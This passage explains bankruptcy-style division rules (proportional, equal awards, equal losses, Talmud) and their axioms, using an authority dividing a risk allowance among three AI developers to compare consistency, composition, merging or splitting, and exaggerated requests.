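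Consistency also prevents an authority from changing its method with the number of developers. Dietzenbacher and colleagues describe a rule that divides proportionally among up to three claimants and uses CEA for four or more. If a fourth developer, D, requests 100 units, CEA gives each developer 50. If D then leaves with its award, the other three share the remaining 150 units proportionally, and A's award drops from 50 to 25.

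### From two developers to any number

*Game theoretic analysis of a bankruptcy problem from the Talmud* (Aumann and Maschler, 1985) shows that every claims problem has exactly one list of awards in which each pair of claimants splits its combined award by concede-and-divide. The Talmud rule is therefore the only consistent rule that agrees with concede-and-divide whenever there are two claimants.

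Kaminski's vessels show that such a list exists. Schecter explains that any two vessels filled to the same height hold the amounts that concede-and-divide would give their owners.

To see why there cannot be a second list, suppose someone proposes 60, 70 and 70 units instead of 50, 75 and 75. Both lists add up to 200, so if one developer gains, another must lose. Here A gains 10 units and B loses 5, so together they hold 130 units instead of 125. Concede-and-divide never gives anyone less when there is more to share, so B should get at least 75 units (the rule gives it 80), but the proposal gives it 70. If the pair's total had fallen instead, A's gain would have broken the rule, because A cannot get more from a smaller total.

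This argument uses only one fact about concede-and-divide, that a larger total never reduces anyone's award. *A Noncooperative View of Consistent Bankruptcy Rules* (Dagan, Serrano and Volij, 1997) states the general result that any two-person method with this property agrees with at most one consistent rule. An authority that insists on consistency can therefore decide how two developers should share and derive the division among twenty from that decision.

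Some two-person methods have no consistent extension. For example, an authority that can't decide between CEA and CEL might average them. With 240 units to share, CEA gives 80 to each developer and CEL gives 0, 70 and 170, so the averages are 40, 75 and 125. But Dietzenbacher and colleagues show that if C leaves with its 125 units, the same average gives A only 32.5 of the remaining 115, instead of 40. No other way of extending the two-person average to three claimants is consistent either. Thomson (2006), in *A Characterization of a Family of Rules*, reports that a weighted average of the two rules has a consistent extension only if all the weight is on one of them.

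Capping requests at the size of the allowance before dividing proportionally causes the same problem. With 200 units, the capped requests are 100, 200 and 200, and the awards are 40, 80 and 80. If C leaves with its 80 units, A and B share the remaining 120. B's request is then capped at 120, and A's award rises from 40 to 54.5.

Dietzenbacher and colleagues derive concede-and-divide from three axioms, which give an authority a reason to start from that rule. Equal treatment of equals requires equal awards for equal requests. Claims truncation invariance requires that any part of a request above the whole allowance have no effect. Minimal rights first allows the authority to begin by giving each claimant whatever would be left if everyone else received their full requests, and then to divide the rest. When A and B share 125 units, B first receives the 25 units that A did not request. B's remaining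 request of 175 then counts as only 100, because only 100 units are left. This equals A's request, so they must split the 100 units equally, as they would under concede-and-divide.

Regulators may prefer a different argument for the Talmud rule. Thomson's survey includes a result by Moreno-Ternero and Villar that the Talmud rule is the only consistent and self-dual rule that meets the 1/n guarantee from the previous section, which gives each developer at least 1/n of its request or of the allowance, whichever is smaller. Random arrival is self-dual and meets the guarantee, but it is not consistent.

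### A common level for everyone

All four rules are consistent, and they share a structure that explains why. The American mathematician Peyton Young described it in 1987. In a parametric rule, each claimant's award depends only on its own request and on one number λ that is the same for everybody:

xᵢ = f(cᵢ, λ).

The function f is continuous and never falls as λ rises. At the lowest value of λ, every claimant receives nothing, and at the highest, every claimant receives its full request. The authority sets λ so that the awards add up to the allowance.

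For the proportional rule, λ is the fraction of each request that the authority grants. For CEA, λ is the common award. For CEL, λ can be the common shortfall with its sign reversed, so that a higher λ means larger awards. For the Talmud rule, λ is the height of the liquid in Kaminski's vessels.

If C leaves with its award of f(300, λ), then f(100, λ) + f(200, λ) remains for A and B. The same λ still uses up this amount exactly, so neither award changes. Under random arrival, by contrast, A's award depends on how many others are in the queue and how much each requests, which no single number can summarize.

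Young also proved a converse: parametric rules are the only rules that satisfy consistency, equal treatment of equals and continuity (small changes in the requests or the allowance never cause large jumps in the awards). Dietzenbacher and colleagues call this one of the most powerful results in the field. But the parametric family includes all four rules and every member of the TAL-θ family, so requiring consistency doesn't narrow the choice among them. Dagan and colleagues note that more than one rule would still qualify if we also required equal treatment, scale invariance and awards that never fall when the allowance grows.

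### Closing down and giving the award back

A developer that shuts down no longer imposes any risk, so its award becomes available to the others. Under the axiom of population monotonicity, as defined in *Historical claims problems*, no existing claimant should receive more when new claimants arrive and the allowance stays the same. Equivalently, no remaining claimant should receive less when another leaves without taking any of the allowance.

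The next table lists the awards if C closes, and if instead a fourth developer, D, enters and requests 300 units. The allowance stays at 200 units.

| Rule | A, B and C | A and B after C closes | A, B, C and D after D enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33.3, 66.7, 100 | 66.7, 133.3 | 22.2, 44.4, 66.7, 66.7 |
| CEA | 66.7, 66.7, 66.7 | 100, 100 | 50, 50, 50, 50 |
| CEL | 0, 50, 150 | 50, 150 | 0, 0, 100, 100 |
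| Talmud | 50, 75, 75 | 50, 150 | 50, 50, 50, 50 |

All four rules satisfy population monotonicity, and this follows from consistency. If C leaves with its award, A's and B's awards don't change. If C then gives its award back, A and B share a larger amount, and under all four rules a larger amount never reduces anyone's award.

The axiom does not determine who benefits. Under the Talmud rule, all 75 units that C gives up go to B, while A stays at 50. Under CEA, A and B gain equally. D's arrival hurts B most under CEL, where B loses its whole award. A developer in B's position would have good reason to try to keep newcomers out under that rule.

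### Reopening the division

Consistency helps an authority that issues licences one at a time. Under the four consistent rules, a new division wouldn't change anyone's share, so nobody has a reason to demand one. Under random arrival, A would want a new division as soon as C had its licence, because A would gain 16.7 units from B.

Consistency helps only if the authority keeps the original requests. Suppose it uses the proportional rule and A has left with 33.3 units. B and C should get 66.7 and 100 of the remaining 166.7. If the authority lets them file new requests and B now asks for 300 units instead of 200, they get 83.3 each. B gains 16.7 units just by asking for more. The rule's consistency doesn't prevent this, because the axiom applies only when the remaining developers' requests stay the same. An authority that wanted the benefit of consistency would have to freeze requests for a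 fixed period, even for developers whose plans had really changed.

Dagan and colleagues assume that claims are fixed and known in a game that extends a two-person method to any number of claimants. A claimant with the largest claim proposes a division, and the others respond in turn. Each can accept its share or reject it and take the proposer to court. The court adds the rejected share to what the proposer currently holds and divides the sum between the two by the two-person method.

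Suppose the court uses concede-and-divide and C proposes 40 units for A, 60 for B and 100 for itself. A rejects the offer, so the court divides A's and C's combined 140 units, giving A 50 and C 90. B also rejects, and the court splits B's and C's combined 150 units equally. The result is the Talmud awards of 50, 75 and 75, which C could have proposed at the start and done no worse. For a large class of two-person methods, the only equilibrium outcome of this game is the division given by the matching consistent rule.

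The game would let developers negotiate while the authority, acting as the court, ruled only on disputes between pairs. But Dagan and colleagues assume that everyone, including the court, knows the claims. If C had inflated its request, the court would base its rulings on the inflated figure, and the game would reproduce the distorted awards.

Consistency also matters when claimants can choose their partners. Gallo and Klaus (2024), in *Stable partitions for proportional generalized claims problems*, study agents who form groups, where each group receives its own sum and all groups divide their sums by the same rule. They build on an earlier result by Gallo and Inarra. If the rule is continuous and consistent, and a larger sum never reduces anyone's award, there is always a stable way to form groups, meaning that no set of agents would all prefer to leave and form a new group. An authority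 that gave allowances to consortia could use this result to choose a rule under which stable consortia exist.

### Raising or lowering the allowance

Suppose the authority has divided 300 units and then finds that it can tolerate only 200. It could ignore the first division and apply the rule again to the original requests. It could also treat the current awards as the new requests and cut those. Composition down requires both methods to give the same awards:

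R(c, E′) = R(R(c, E), E′) whenever E′ < E.

Composition up is the matching axiom for an increase. The authority can either start again with the larger allowance or let everyone keep their awards and divide the extra units according to the unmet parts of the requests:

R(c, E′) = R(c, E) + R(c − R(c, E), E′ − E) whenever E′ > E.

The table shows the cut from 300 to 200 units, with awards to A, B and C in that order.

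| Rule | Awards from 300 units | Cut to 200, using the original requests | Cut to 200, using the awards as requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 50, 100, 150 | 33.3, 66.7, 100 | 33.3, 66.7, 100 |
| CEA | 100, 100, 100 | 66.7, 66.7, 66.7 | 66.7, 66.7, 66.7 |
| CEL | 0, 100, 200 | 0, 50, 150 | 0, 50, 150 |
| Talmud | 50, 100, 150 | 50, 75, 75 | 25, 62.5, 112.5 |

The Talmud rule fails because its switching point, half of the total requested, moves. The allowance of 200 units is one third of the original requests, so the rule equalises awards. If the 300 units that the developers already hold become the new requests, the allowance is two thirds of the total, so the rule equalises losses. Each developer first gets half of its new request, which is 25 units for A, 50 for B and 75 for C. Equal losses of 33.3 units would leave A with less than its half, so A stays at 25, and B and C each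 lose 37.5.

A and B would therefore want the authority to recalculate from the original requests, and C would want it to cut current awards. C would gain 37.5 units if it won that argument, and each side could call its method the natural one.

The Talmud rule also fails when the allowance grows from 200 to 300. The developers start with 50, 75 and 75 units, which leaves unmet requests of 50, 125 and 225. Applied to those unmet requests, the rule divides the extra 100 units into 25, 37.5 and 37.5, for totals of 75, 112.5 and 112.5. A fresh division of all 300 units gives 50, 100 and 150, so this time A is better off without one. Each failure implies the other, because composition up and composition down are duals and the Talmud rule is its own dual.

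The other three rules pass both tests for any requests and allowances. Under the proportional rule, granting half of each request and then reducing each award to two thirds of its size is the same as granting one third of each request. Under CEA, a cap of 100 followed by a cap of 66.7 has the same effect as the lower cap alone. Under CEL, successive equal losses add up to one larger equal loss, and a developer whose award has reached zero stays at zero.

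How much this should count against the Talmud rule depends on how the authority handles changes. If it commits in advance to recalculating from the original requests after every change, the conflict never arises. But it must then keep using old requests, which may describe systems that the developers have since built or abandoned. Cutting current awards has the advantage that developers can't submit new figures, although any exaggeration in the first round carries over into the awards. Under the three rules that satisfy composition down, cutting current awards gives each developer the same amount as recalculating from the original requests.

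### The three rules that pass every test

Moulin (2000), in *Priority Rules and Other Asymmetric Rationing Methods*, determined which rules satisfy consistency, composition up, composition down and scale invariance. Only the proportional rule, CEA and CEL satisfy all four axioms and also treat equals equally. The Talmud rule and every other compromise between CEA and CEL in the TAL-θ family are consistent and scale invariant and treat equals equally, so they must fail at least one of the composition axioms.

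Moulin's four axioms alone allow many more rules, and Thomson's 2006 paper describes the whole family. Under these rules, the authority sorts claimants into ordered priority classes and fully satisfies one class before giving anything to the next, as bankruptcy law does with secured and unsecured creditors. Within a class of three or more, it uses the proportional rule or a weighted version of CEA or CEL. A weighted CEA multiplies the common level by each claimant's weight. If C had a weight of 2 because of a better safety record, while A and B had weights of 1, the awards from 200 units would be 50 each for A and B and 100 for C.

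Thomson argues that fairness may require unequal treatment of equal claims when claimants differ in other ways. Moulin seems to have softened his language on this point. He called methods that treat equal claims unequally "inequitable" in his working paper, *Priority Rules and Other Inequitable Rationing Methods* (1998), and "asymmetric" in the published version.

Thomson shows that weighting can make a rule fail both composition axioms, as it does for the proportional rule. Suppose two developers request 60 and 20 units, and each unit of the second request counts double. From 60 units they receive 40 and 20. If the authority then cuts the allowance to 40 units, applying the rule to the original requests gives 24 and 16, but applying it to the current awards gives 20 and 20.

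The theorem needs at least three potential claimants, because consistency rules nothing out when there are only two. If the only claimants were two states, other even-handed rules would also pass the remaining tests. For requests of 100 and 150 units, one rule in Thomson's family would split the first 100 units equally, then give one third of each further unit to the state with the smaller request and two thirds to the other. This compromise between CEA and proportional division satisfies both composition axioms.

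Moulin's theorem also depends on scale invariance, which an authority may reject for catastrophic risk. An authority that does so cannot use the theorem to limit its choice to three rules. Thomson's survey describes the larger family of rules that Chambers found in 2006 when he kept both composition axioms and dropped scale invariance.

The result changes even more if the authority can only give out whole units. Moulin proves that fixed queues are then the only rules that satisfy consistency and the two composition axioms. That would be a serious problem if each unit were, for example, permission for one large training run. The authority would have to give up one of the three axioms or accept that two developers with identical requests might receive very different awards.

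Of the three rules that remain in the divisible case, only CEA meets the 1/n guarantee. Thomson reports a stronger result by Yeh (2008), who showed that CEA is the only rule that satisfies the guarantee, consistency and composition up. An authority that cares about small developers and expects to loosen its limit over time therefore has a good argument for CEA, if it can accept how little weight the rule gives to large needs.

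### When past awards count

All of these axioms treat each division as if it had no past, apart from the awards that a change in the allowance carries over. An authority that divided risk every year would probably hear complaints from developers that had done badly the year before. *Historical claims problems*, from December 2025, contains a model for this situation. It proceeds in three steps:

1. Add each claimant's past shortfalls to its present request.
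2. Apply an ordinary rule to these adjusted requests.
3. If this gives a claimant more than its present request, cut its award to that request and share the excess equally among the others, again up to their requests.

Suppose the authority used CEL last year and awarded A, B and C 0, 50 and 150 units, leaving shortfalls of 100, 150 and 150. If they request 100, 200 and 300 again, adding the shortfalls raises their requests to 200, 350 and 450. The proportional rule now gives them 40, 70 and 90 units instead of 33.3, 66.7 and 100, which partly compensates A for receiving nothing last year. The Talmud rule gives each 66.7 units instead of 50, 75 and 75. In this example, the adjustment doesn't change the awards under CEA or CEL.

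If the ordinary rule satisfies scale invariance, meets the 1/n guarantee, or never reduces an award when the allowance grows, the version adjusted for history does too. Equal treatment also carries over, but only for claimants with the same present requests, past requests and past awards.

A rule that takes past shortfalls into account may fail consistency, both composition axioms, population monotonicity, self-duality and claims monotonicity. For example, three claimants request 10, 5 and 2 units and have past shortfalls of 5, 5 and 18. The equal-losses rule with history gives them 9, 4 and 2 from an allowance of 15. If the allowance falls to 9, a fresh division gives 4.5, 2.5 and 2, but cutting the existing awards gives 4.25, 2.75 and 2. The proportional rule with history can also fail consistency, though by a smaller margin. When one of four claimants leaves with its award, another's award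 moves from 2.19 to 2.20.

The failure of population monotonicity is larger. Two claimants request 2 and 15 units and receive 1.2 and 13.8 from an allowance of 15. A third then joins, requesting only 1 unit but with a past shortfall of 100, and the first claimant's award rises to 2. Because of its past shortfall, the newcomer is allotted far more than it can use, and the first claimant receives some of the excess, mostly at the second claimant's expense. The evidence that claims monotonicity fails is weaker, because the counterexample uses a contrived queue whose order depends on the requests. It does not show that any of the four rules would give a developer less for requesting more.

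Counting past shortfalls also rewards exaggeration a second time when developers write their own requests. If the authority uses the proportional rule in both years and every developer is honest, A gets 33.3 units each year. If A instead requests 200 units in the first year, it gets 57.1 and records a shortfall of 142.9. In the second year A honestly requests 100 units, but the authority adds the inflated shortfall, which raises the request to 242.9. A then gets 44.2 units.

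## Splitting one claimant into several, or merging several into one

Consistency and population monotonicity concern developers that actually leave or arrive. Developers can also change the list of claimants on paper. C could file through three subsidiaries that request 100 units each, and A and B could set up a joint venture that requests 300. De Frutos (1999), in *Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem*, gives the examples of a bank that transfers parts of its claim to subsidiary banks and a husband and wife who present themselves as one creditor.

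In these examples, the awards change under three of the four rules even though nobody inflates a request. The requests still add up to 600 units, and the allowance is still 200.

| Rule | C as one claimant | C as three subsidiaries | A and B separately | A and B as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CEA | 66.7 | 120 | 133.3 | 100 |
| CEL | 150 | 60 | 50 | 100 |
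| Talmud | 75 | 120 | 125 | 100 |

CEA gives equal amounts to every listed claimant. When C's three subsidiaries replace C, five claimants share the 200 units and each receives 40. C therefore collects 120 in total, while A and B each drop from 66.7 to 40. With 30 subsidiaries requesting 10 units each, C would collect 187.5 units, leaving 6.25 each for A and B.

Under CEL, each claimant bears a loss, so claimants can benefit from merging. A and B lose 100 and 150 units when they file separately, but a total of only 200 as a joint venture. Their combined award rises from 50 to 100, and C's award falls by the same amount. If A and C merged instead, they would receive the whole allowance and B would get nothing.

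### Merging, splitting and transferring

Suppose a group of claimants files as one, with a request equal to the sum of theirs, while the allowance and everyone else's requests stay the same. Let y be the award to the merged claimant and Σxᵢ the total the members would receive if they filed separately.

- A rule is merging-proof if y ≤ Σxᵢ in every claims problem, so no group gains by filing as one.
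- A rule is splitting-proof if y ≥ Σxᵢ in every claims problem, so no claimant gains by filing as several.

De Frutos calls a rule non-manipulable if it has both properties, which requires y = Σxᵢ.

Claimants can also move requests among themselves without changing the number of claimants. *Non-Manipulable Division Rules in Claim Problems and Generalizations* (Ju, Miyagawa and Sakai, 2005) studies rules under which no group can change its total award this way. CEA is not one of them. If A, B and C request 100, 200 and 300 units and there are 400 to share, CEA gives them 100, 150 and 150. If B hands a project with a risk of 50 units to A, the requests become 150, 150 and 300, and each developer receives 133.3. A and B together then hold 266.7 units instead of 250. B's award has fallen, but A can pay B enough to leave both better off.

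A transfer amounts to a merger followed by a split, so a rule that is immune to both is also immune to transfers. The reverse is not true, because a rule that gives everyone the same amount regardless of requests is immune to transfers but lets any claimant gain by splitting into several.

### Why only the proportional rule is immune to both

O'Neill proved in his 1982 paper that the proportional rule is the only one that is merging-proof and splitting-proof and satisfies a few other axioms. Ju and colleagues list these as balance, continuity, anonymity (names don't affect awards) and null consistency (removing a claimant that requests nothing doesn't change the other awards).

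Our three developers are enough to show the core of the argument. Under any rule immune to both manipulations, B and C receive the same joint award if they merge. The awards still add up to 200, so A's award stays the same too. A's award therefore depends only on its own request, the total requested and the allowance, not on how many claimants request the other 500 units.

We can therefore replace B and C with five claimants that request 100 units each. A is now one of six claimants with the same request, and equal treatment gives each of them 200 / 6 = 33.3 units. To find C's award, we replace A and B with three claimants of 100 units each and split C into three as well. There are again six equal claimants, and the three that replaced C receive 100 units in total. The same method gives B 66.7 units, so all three awards are the proportional ones.

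In general, a claimant whose request is s/t of the total must receive s/t of the allowance. If its share of the total is not an exact fraction, the authority can compare its request with slightly smaller and slightly larger ones whose shares are. Under an immune rule, a larger request never brings a smaller award, so the claimant's award must lie between the awards for those two requests. As the comparisons get closer, only the proportional award remains possible.

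Later authors found that most of O'Neill's companion axioms were unnecessary. Ju and colleagues credit Youngsub Chun with removing null consistency in 1988. De Frutos then showed that anonymity and continuity are also unnecessary if awards are never negative, which O'Neill's model already requires. Even equal treatment follows from immunity. One of de Frutos's examples is a rule that gives everything to the claimant with the lowest number. This rule is not immune, because claimant 3 can file part of its claim under the unused number 1 and collect the whole estate.

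Ju and colleagues showed that the result holds even if claimants can merge only in pairs and split only in two. Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter (2023), in *Remarks on solidarity in bankruptcy problems when agents merge or split*, mention a 2022 result that considers only manipulations by identical claimants. It also leaves only the proportional rule, provided a standard monotonicity or continuity axiom is added. An authority that stopped all but the simplest restructurings would therefore gain little freedom in choosing a rule.

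### When only one manipulation is possible

Calleja and colleagues note that legal or practical constraints often allow mergers or splits but not both. Married taxpayers in some countries can choose to file jointly, for example, but one taxpayer cannot file as two. States that share a risk allowance under a treaty could similarly apply as a bloc but could hardly create new states to collect more awards. Companies can set up subsidiaries cheaply, so splitting is probably the greater worry in a national scheme.

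De Frutos found that a parametric rule, which gives each claimant an award of the form f(cᵢ, λ), is merging-proof if and only if f is concave in the request at every λ, meaning that each extra unit requested adds no more to the award than the unit before it. The rule is splitting-proof if and only if f is convex in the request at every λ, meaning that each extra unit adds at least as much as the one before.

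Under CEA, the award min(cᵢ, λ) rises one for one with the request until it reaches λ, then stays flat. This function is concave, so CEA is merging-proof. Under CEL, the award max(cᵢ − λ, 0) stays at zero until the request exceeds the common loss λ, then rises one for one. This function is convex, so CEL is splitting-proof. Under the proportional rule, the award is a straight line, which is both concave and convex, so the rule is both merging-proof and splitting-proof. *Manipulation via merging and splitting in claims problems*, a 2003 paper by Biung-Ghi Ju, gives a similar characterization for manipulations involving only two claimants at a time.

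Because a request of zero receives nothing, a convex f grants a larger request at least as large a fraction of its amount as a smaller one. A splitting-proof parametric rule therefore can never favour small developers over large ones the way CEA does.

The conflict is sharpest with the 1/n guarantee. Suppose two developers each request 300 units and there are 100 to share. Under the guarantee, the authority must give each developer half of the allowance, or 50 units. If one of them splits into two claimants of 150 units, each of the three claimants must get a third, or 33.3 units. The developer that split then gets 66.7 units instead of 50. Therefore, no rule that meets the guarantee can be splitting-proof.

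### The Talmud rule and its relatives

The Talmud rule is neither merging-proof nor splitting-proof. De Frutos proved that if a rule has one of these properties, its dual has the other. The Talmud rule is its own dual, so if it had either property it would have both, and only the proportional rule has both. The random arrival rule is also its own dual, so it has neither property for the same reason.

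Under the Talmud rule, whether claimants gain by splitting or merging depends on the size of the allowance. With 200 units, which is less than half of all requests, C gains by splitting and A and B lose by merging. With 400 units, A and B gain by merging, because they receive 200 units as one claimant and 175 separately, while C loses by splitting into three, because its award falls from 225 to 180.

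Moreno-Ternero (2007), in *Bankruptcy rules and coalitional manipulation*, extended the analysis to the whole TAL-θ family. According to Zumer and colleagues, claimants cannot gain by merging under a rule in this family when the ratio of the allowance to total requests is below θ, and cannot gain by splitting when it is above θ. When the ratio equals θ, they cannot gain by either. Here the ratio is one third, so claimants cannot gain by splitting under the rule with θ = ¼. C receives 125 units as one claimant but only 75 in total as three. However, A and B can raise their joint award from 75 to 100 by merging.

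Restructuring does not change the allowance or the total requested, so developers cannot use it to move the allowance's share of requests from one side of θ to the other. The authority could do so by changing the allowance. If it raised the limit from 200 units to 400 under the Talmud rule, C would want to merge its subsidiaries back into one company. The authority might try to avoid rewarding either splitting or merging by always setting θ equal to the allowance's share of requests, but each developer would then receive that fraction of its request, which is proportional division.

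### Telling the merging-proof rules apart

Calleja and colleagues list Piniles' rule, named after a nineteenth-century author, as also merging-proof. It applies CEA to half of each request and then, if any allowance remains, applies CEA again to the other halves. With 200 units it gives the same awards as the Talmud rule, but with 400 it gives 83.3 to A, 133.3 to B and 183.3 to C.

Yin, Calleja and Izquierdo Aznar (2025) prove in *Claims manipulations discriminate between egalitarian rules* that CEA is the only rule that is consistent, merging-proof and contraction independent. Contraction independence requires that awards stay the same if some requests fall but still cover the original awards. If C lowers its request from 300 units to 200, everyone still receives 66.7 units under CEA, but under the proportional rule A and B gain 6.7 and 13.3 units from C. By duality, Yin and colleagues obtain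 a matching characterization of CEL based on resistance to splitting.

They also prove a version without consistency, using a stronger form of merging-proofness that Calleja and colleagues examine. Under the ordinary axiom, a merging group does not gain, so the outsiders as a whole do not lose, but one outsider may still lose to another. Under the stronger axiom, no individual outsider loses. Calleja and colleagues illustrate the difference with a rule that divides proportionally if no claim exceeds 10, and by CEA otherwise. Four claimants with claims of 10, 6, 5 and 3 share 12 units and receive 5, 3, 2.5 and 1.5. If the middle two merge, their claim of 11 triggers CEA, and the largest claimant and the merged pair receive 4.5 each, while the smallest claimant receives 3. The merged pair loses one unit, but the largest claimant also loses half a unit, although it took no part in the merger.

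If a rule is merging-proof and consistent, and never reduces an award when the allowance grows, then a merger between two developers cannot reduce any other developer's award. The equal-awards rule (CEA) meets all three conditions.

### Treating affiliated firms as one claimant

The authority could disregard a split by grouping affiliated firms before it divides the allowance, instead of choosing a rule that resists splitting. Economists call such groups a priori unions, and Thomson's survey includes them among the extensions of O'Neill's model.

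In a common two-stage method, the authority adds up the requests within each union and divides the allowance among the unions as if each were a single claimant. It then divides each union's award among its members, by the same rule or another one. If C files through three subsidiaries under CEA, their union requests 300 units and is awarded 66.7, and each subsidiary receives 22.2. C gains nothing by splitting, whichever rule the authority uses.

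Grouping can change the awards of separate developers, however. If the authority wrongly treats A and B as affiliates under CEA, their union receives 100 units and each gets 50 instead of 66.7. Under CEL, the union also receives 100 units, but dividing those units by CEL gives them all to B, which would have received only 50 on its own. Developers would therefore try to hide real affiliations under CEA and invent affiliations under CEL. Under the proportional rule, dividing in two stages gives A and B the same 33.3 and 66.7 units as a direct division, so grouping separate developers or missing a real affiliation doesn't change anyone's award.

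An ownership test would have to establish who decides which systems each firm builds and runs, and whether one firm can use another's award. Shareholdings are only a rough guide to both. A company might own 49% of each of three labs and direct all of them through contracts for computing power, while an investment fund might own large stakes in two rivals without directing either. The authority would also have to fix the groups before developers knew which division rule would apply, because otherwise developers could reorganise to suit the rule.

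Incentives can change group membership even when everyone knows who belongs to which group. In *Bargaining and membership*, Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga model games in which each player decides whether to stay in its group or act alone. They show that players who consider only their immediate gain always reach an equilibrium. The groups that result may be stable, but an authority would still have to check whether a developer that left its group on paper had become independent in practice.

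Affiliates may also have obligations to one another, which makes splitting harder to control. *An Axiomatization of the Proportional Rule in Financial Networks* (Csóka and Herings, 2021) studies firms that both owe and are owed money. A firm could move all its debts into a new company with no assets and never pay them. Insolvency law forbids this, but the paper proves that no reasonable rule for such networks is immune to every split and merger. *Merging-splitting-proofness in financial systems* (Calleja Cortés and Llerena Garrés, 2026) attributes this impossibility partly to limited liability, which protects owners from their company's debts. A developer could similarly put its most dangerous systems in a subsidiary that could not afford a fine, so the authority should treat affiliates as one for penalties as well as for awards.

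Even a perfect ownership test would not stop independent firms from transferring requests to each other. Under CEL, A could assign its whole request of 100 units to B and share the proceeds. The requests would then be 0, 300 and 300, and B would receive 100 units, the same as a joint venture would have received. Ju and colleagues prove that ruling out gains from such transfers is enough to restore the original theorem. With a fixed list of at least three claimants, the proportional rule is the only one that gives nothing for a request of zero and prevents any pair from gaining by a transfer.

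The authority can do without the immunity axiom only if it can identify firms under common control and stop requests from moving between firms. It could tie each request to a named system and bar other developers from filing for it, although this would block some legitimate sales and partnerships. A treaty among a few states might meet both conditions, since everyone knows which states exist and governments would find it hard to disguise a large project as another country's.

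With companies, the authority would have to weigh the cost of this policing against the benefits of a rule other than proportional division. CEA protects small developers. Ertemel (2026) shows in *An Enforcement Foundation for Constrained Equal Awards* that it also needs the fewest audits in a simple model of exaggerated claims. But under CEA, a developer that could hide its ownership of 30 subsidiaries would take almost the whole allowance.

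## Requests that nobody checks

A developer can enlarge its award without subsidiaries or partners by asking for more. Suppose the requests of 100, 200 and 300 units are all truthful, and the authority has 200 units to divide but cannot check the requests. The table shows how each developer's award changes if it alone doubles its request.

| Rule | A asks for 200 | B asks for 400 | C asks for 600 |
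|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 33.3 → 57.1 | 66.7 → 100 | 100 → 133.3 |
| CEA | 66.7 → 66.7 | 66.7 → 66.7 | 66.7 → 66.7 |
| CEL | 0 → 33.3 | 50 → 150 | 150 → 200 |
| Talmud | 50 → 66.7 | 75 → 75 | 75 → 75 |

Under the proportional rule, A's extra 23.8 units come from B, which loses 9.5, and C, which loses 14.3. Exaggeration raises awards most under CEL, where B can triple its award and C can take the whole allowance. Only A can gain by exaggerating under the Talmud rule, and nobody can under CEA.

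One developer's exaggeration also gives the others a reason to exaggerate. If B and C double their requests while A stays honest, A's proportional award drops from 33.3 units to 18.2. A can get back to 33.3 by doubling its request too, which leaves all three with the awards they would have received if everyone had been honest. The authority then sees requests for 1,200 units and cannot tell that the true claims add up to 600.

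Doubling every request changes the awards under CEL and the Talmud rule. Under CEL, C gets all 200 units and B loses its 50. Under the Talmud rule, everyone gets 66.7 units, so A gains 16.7 and the other two lose 8.3 each.

CEA looks immune to exaggeration in the table only because every developer truly needs more than the common level of 66.7 units. If A needs only 40 and requests 40, the awards are 40, 80 and 80. If it requests 100 instead, it gets 66.7, and B and C each lose 13.3. Under CEA, a developer gains by raising its request only up to the common level. The Talmud rule caps each award at half the request, so larger exaggerations can still raise a developer's award. If A needed 40 and requested 40, it would get only 20, and it would have to request at least 133.3 to get 66.7.

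A larger allowance raises the common level, which leaves more room for exaggeration under CEA. With 500 units to share, honest requests of 100, 200 and 300 receive awards of 100, 200 and 200. If A doubled its request to 200, its award would rise from 100 to 166.7.

### Requests larger than the allowance

C asks for 300 units when only 200 exist, so it could not receive its full request even if it were the only developer. One of the axioms behind concede-and-divide, claims truncation invariance, requires a rule to ignore the extra 100 units.

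*The TAL-family of rules for bankruptcy problems* (Moreno-Ternero and Villar, 2006) shows that rules in the TAL-θ family satisfy the axiom if θ is at least ½ and violate it otherwise. CEA and the Talmud rule therefore satisfy it, and CEL does not. CEL awards 0, 50 and 150 units when C's request counts as 300 units, but 0, 100 and 100 when it counts as 200, so C gains 50 units by requesting 100 more than the whole allowance. The proportional rule also violates the axiom, but C gains less, getting 100 units with its full request and 80 with the reduced one.

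The axiom explains why B's and C's awards stay at 75 in the Talmud row of the table. B and C already request at least the whole allowance, so requesting more has no effect. The axiom does not restrict A, which can double its request to 200 without exceeding the allowance.

With more developers, the axiom limits exaggeration even less. Suppose twenty developers each need 20 units and there are still 200 to share. The authority cuts any request above 200 down to 200 and then divides proportionally, which satisfies the axiom. If every developer asked for what it needed, each would get 10 units. If one asked for 200 instead, ten times its need, and the others stayed honest, it would get about 69, because its request would not exceed the allowance and so would not be cut.

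Cutting requests this way can even make exaggeration more rewarding. With our three developers, dividing the allowance in proportion to the reduced requests gives A 40 units. If A doubles its request, all three requests count as 200 and A gets 66.7, a gain of 26.7 units. Under the ordinary proportional rule, A would gain 23.8 units by doubling its request.

### Why the axiom leads to equal awards

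Dagan (1996), in *New Characterizations of Old Bankruptcy Rules*, proved that CEA is the only rule that satisfies claims truncation invariance, equal treatment of equals and composition up (dividing an allowance in stages gives the same awards as dividing it at once). He called claims truncation invariance "independence of irrelevant claims".

We can see why by dividing the 200 units in instalments. The first instalment is 100 units. All three requests are at least that large, so they all count as 100, and equal treatment gives each developer 33.3 units. The unmet requests are now 66.7, 166.7 and 266.7. The next instalment is 66.7 units, the size of A's unmet request, so all three again count as equal and each developer gets another 22.2. The last 33.3 units are less than the 44.4 A still lacks, so the developers split them equally too, and each ends up with 66.7. Composition up requires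 the authority to reach the same result when it divides all 200 units at once.

With a larger allowance, the instalments would continue in the same way and bring A ever closer to 100 units. After that, only B and C would share, as in the filling procedure for CEA. The other three rules each fail one of Dagan's axioms. The proportional rule and CEL fail truncation invariance, and the Talmud rule fails composition up.

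*Proportionality, Equality, and Duality in Bankruptcy Problems with Nontransferable Utility* (Dietzenbacher, Estévez-Fernández and colleagues, 2016) extends the theorem to claimants who measure their benefits on different scales. It also proves a result that bears more directly on exaggeration, that CEA is the only rule that treats equals equally and satisfies independence of larger claims. Under this property, a claimant's award stays the same when those with larger claims raise them further.

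The Talmud rule does not offer this protection. With 400 units to share, the awards are 50, 125 and 225. If C doubles its request to 600, its award rises to 250 and B's falls to 100. Under CEA, B would keep its 150 units however much C raised its request. But independence of larger claims protects a developer only against requests larger than its own. When a developer that needs 40 units asks for 100, as in the earlier example, developers with larger requests receive less.

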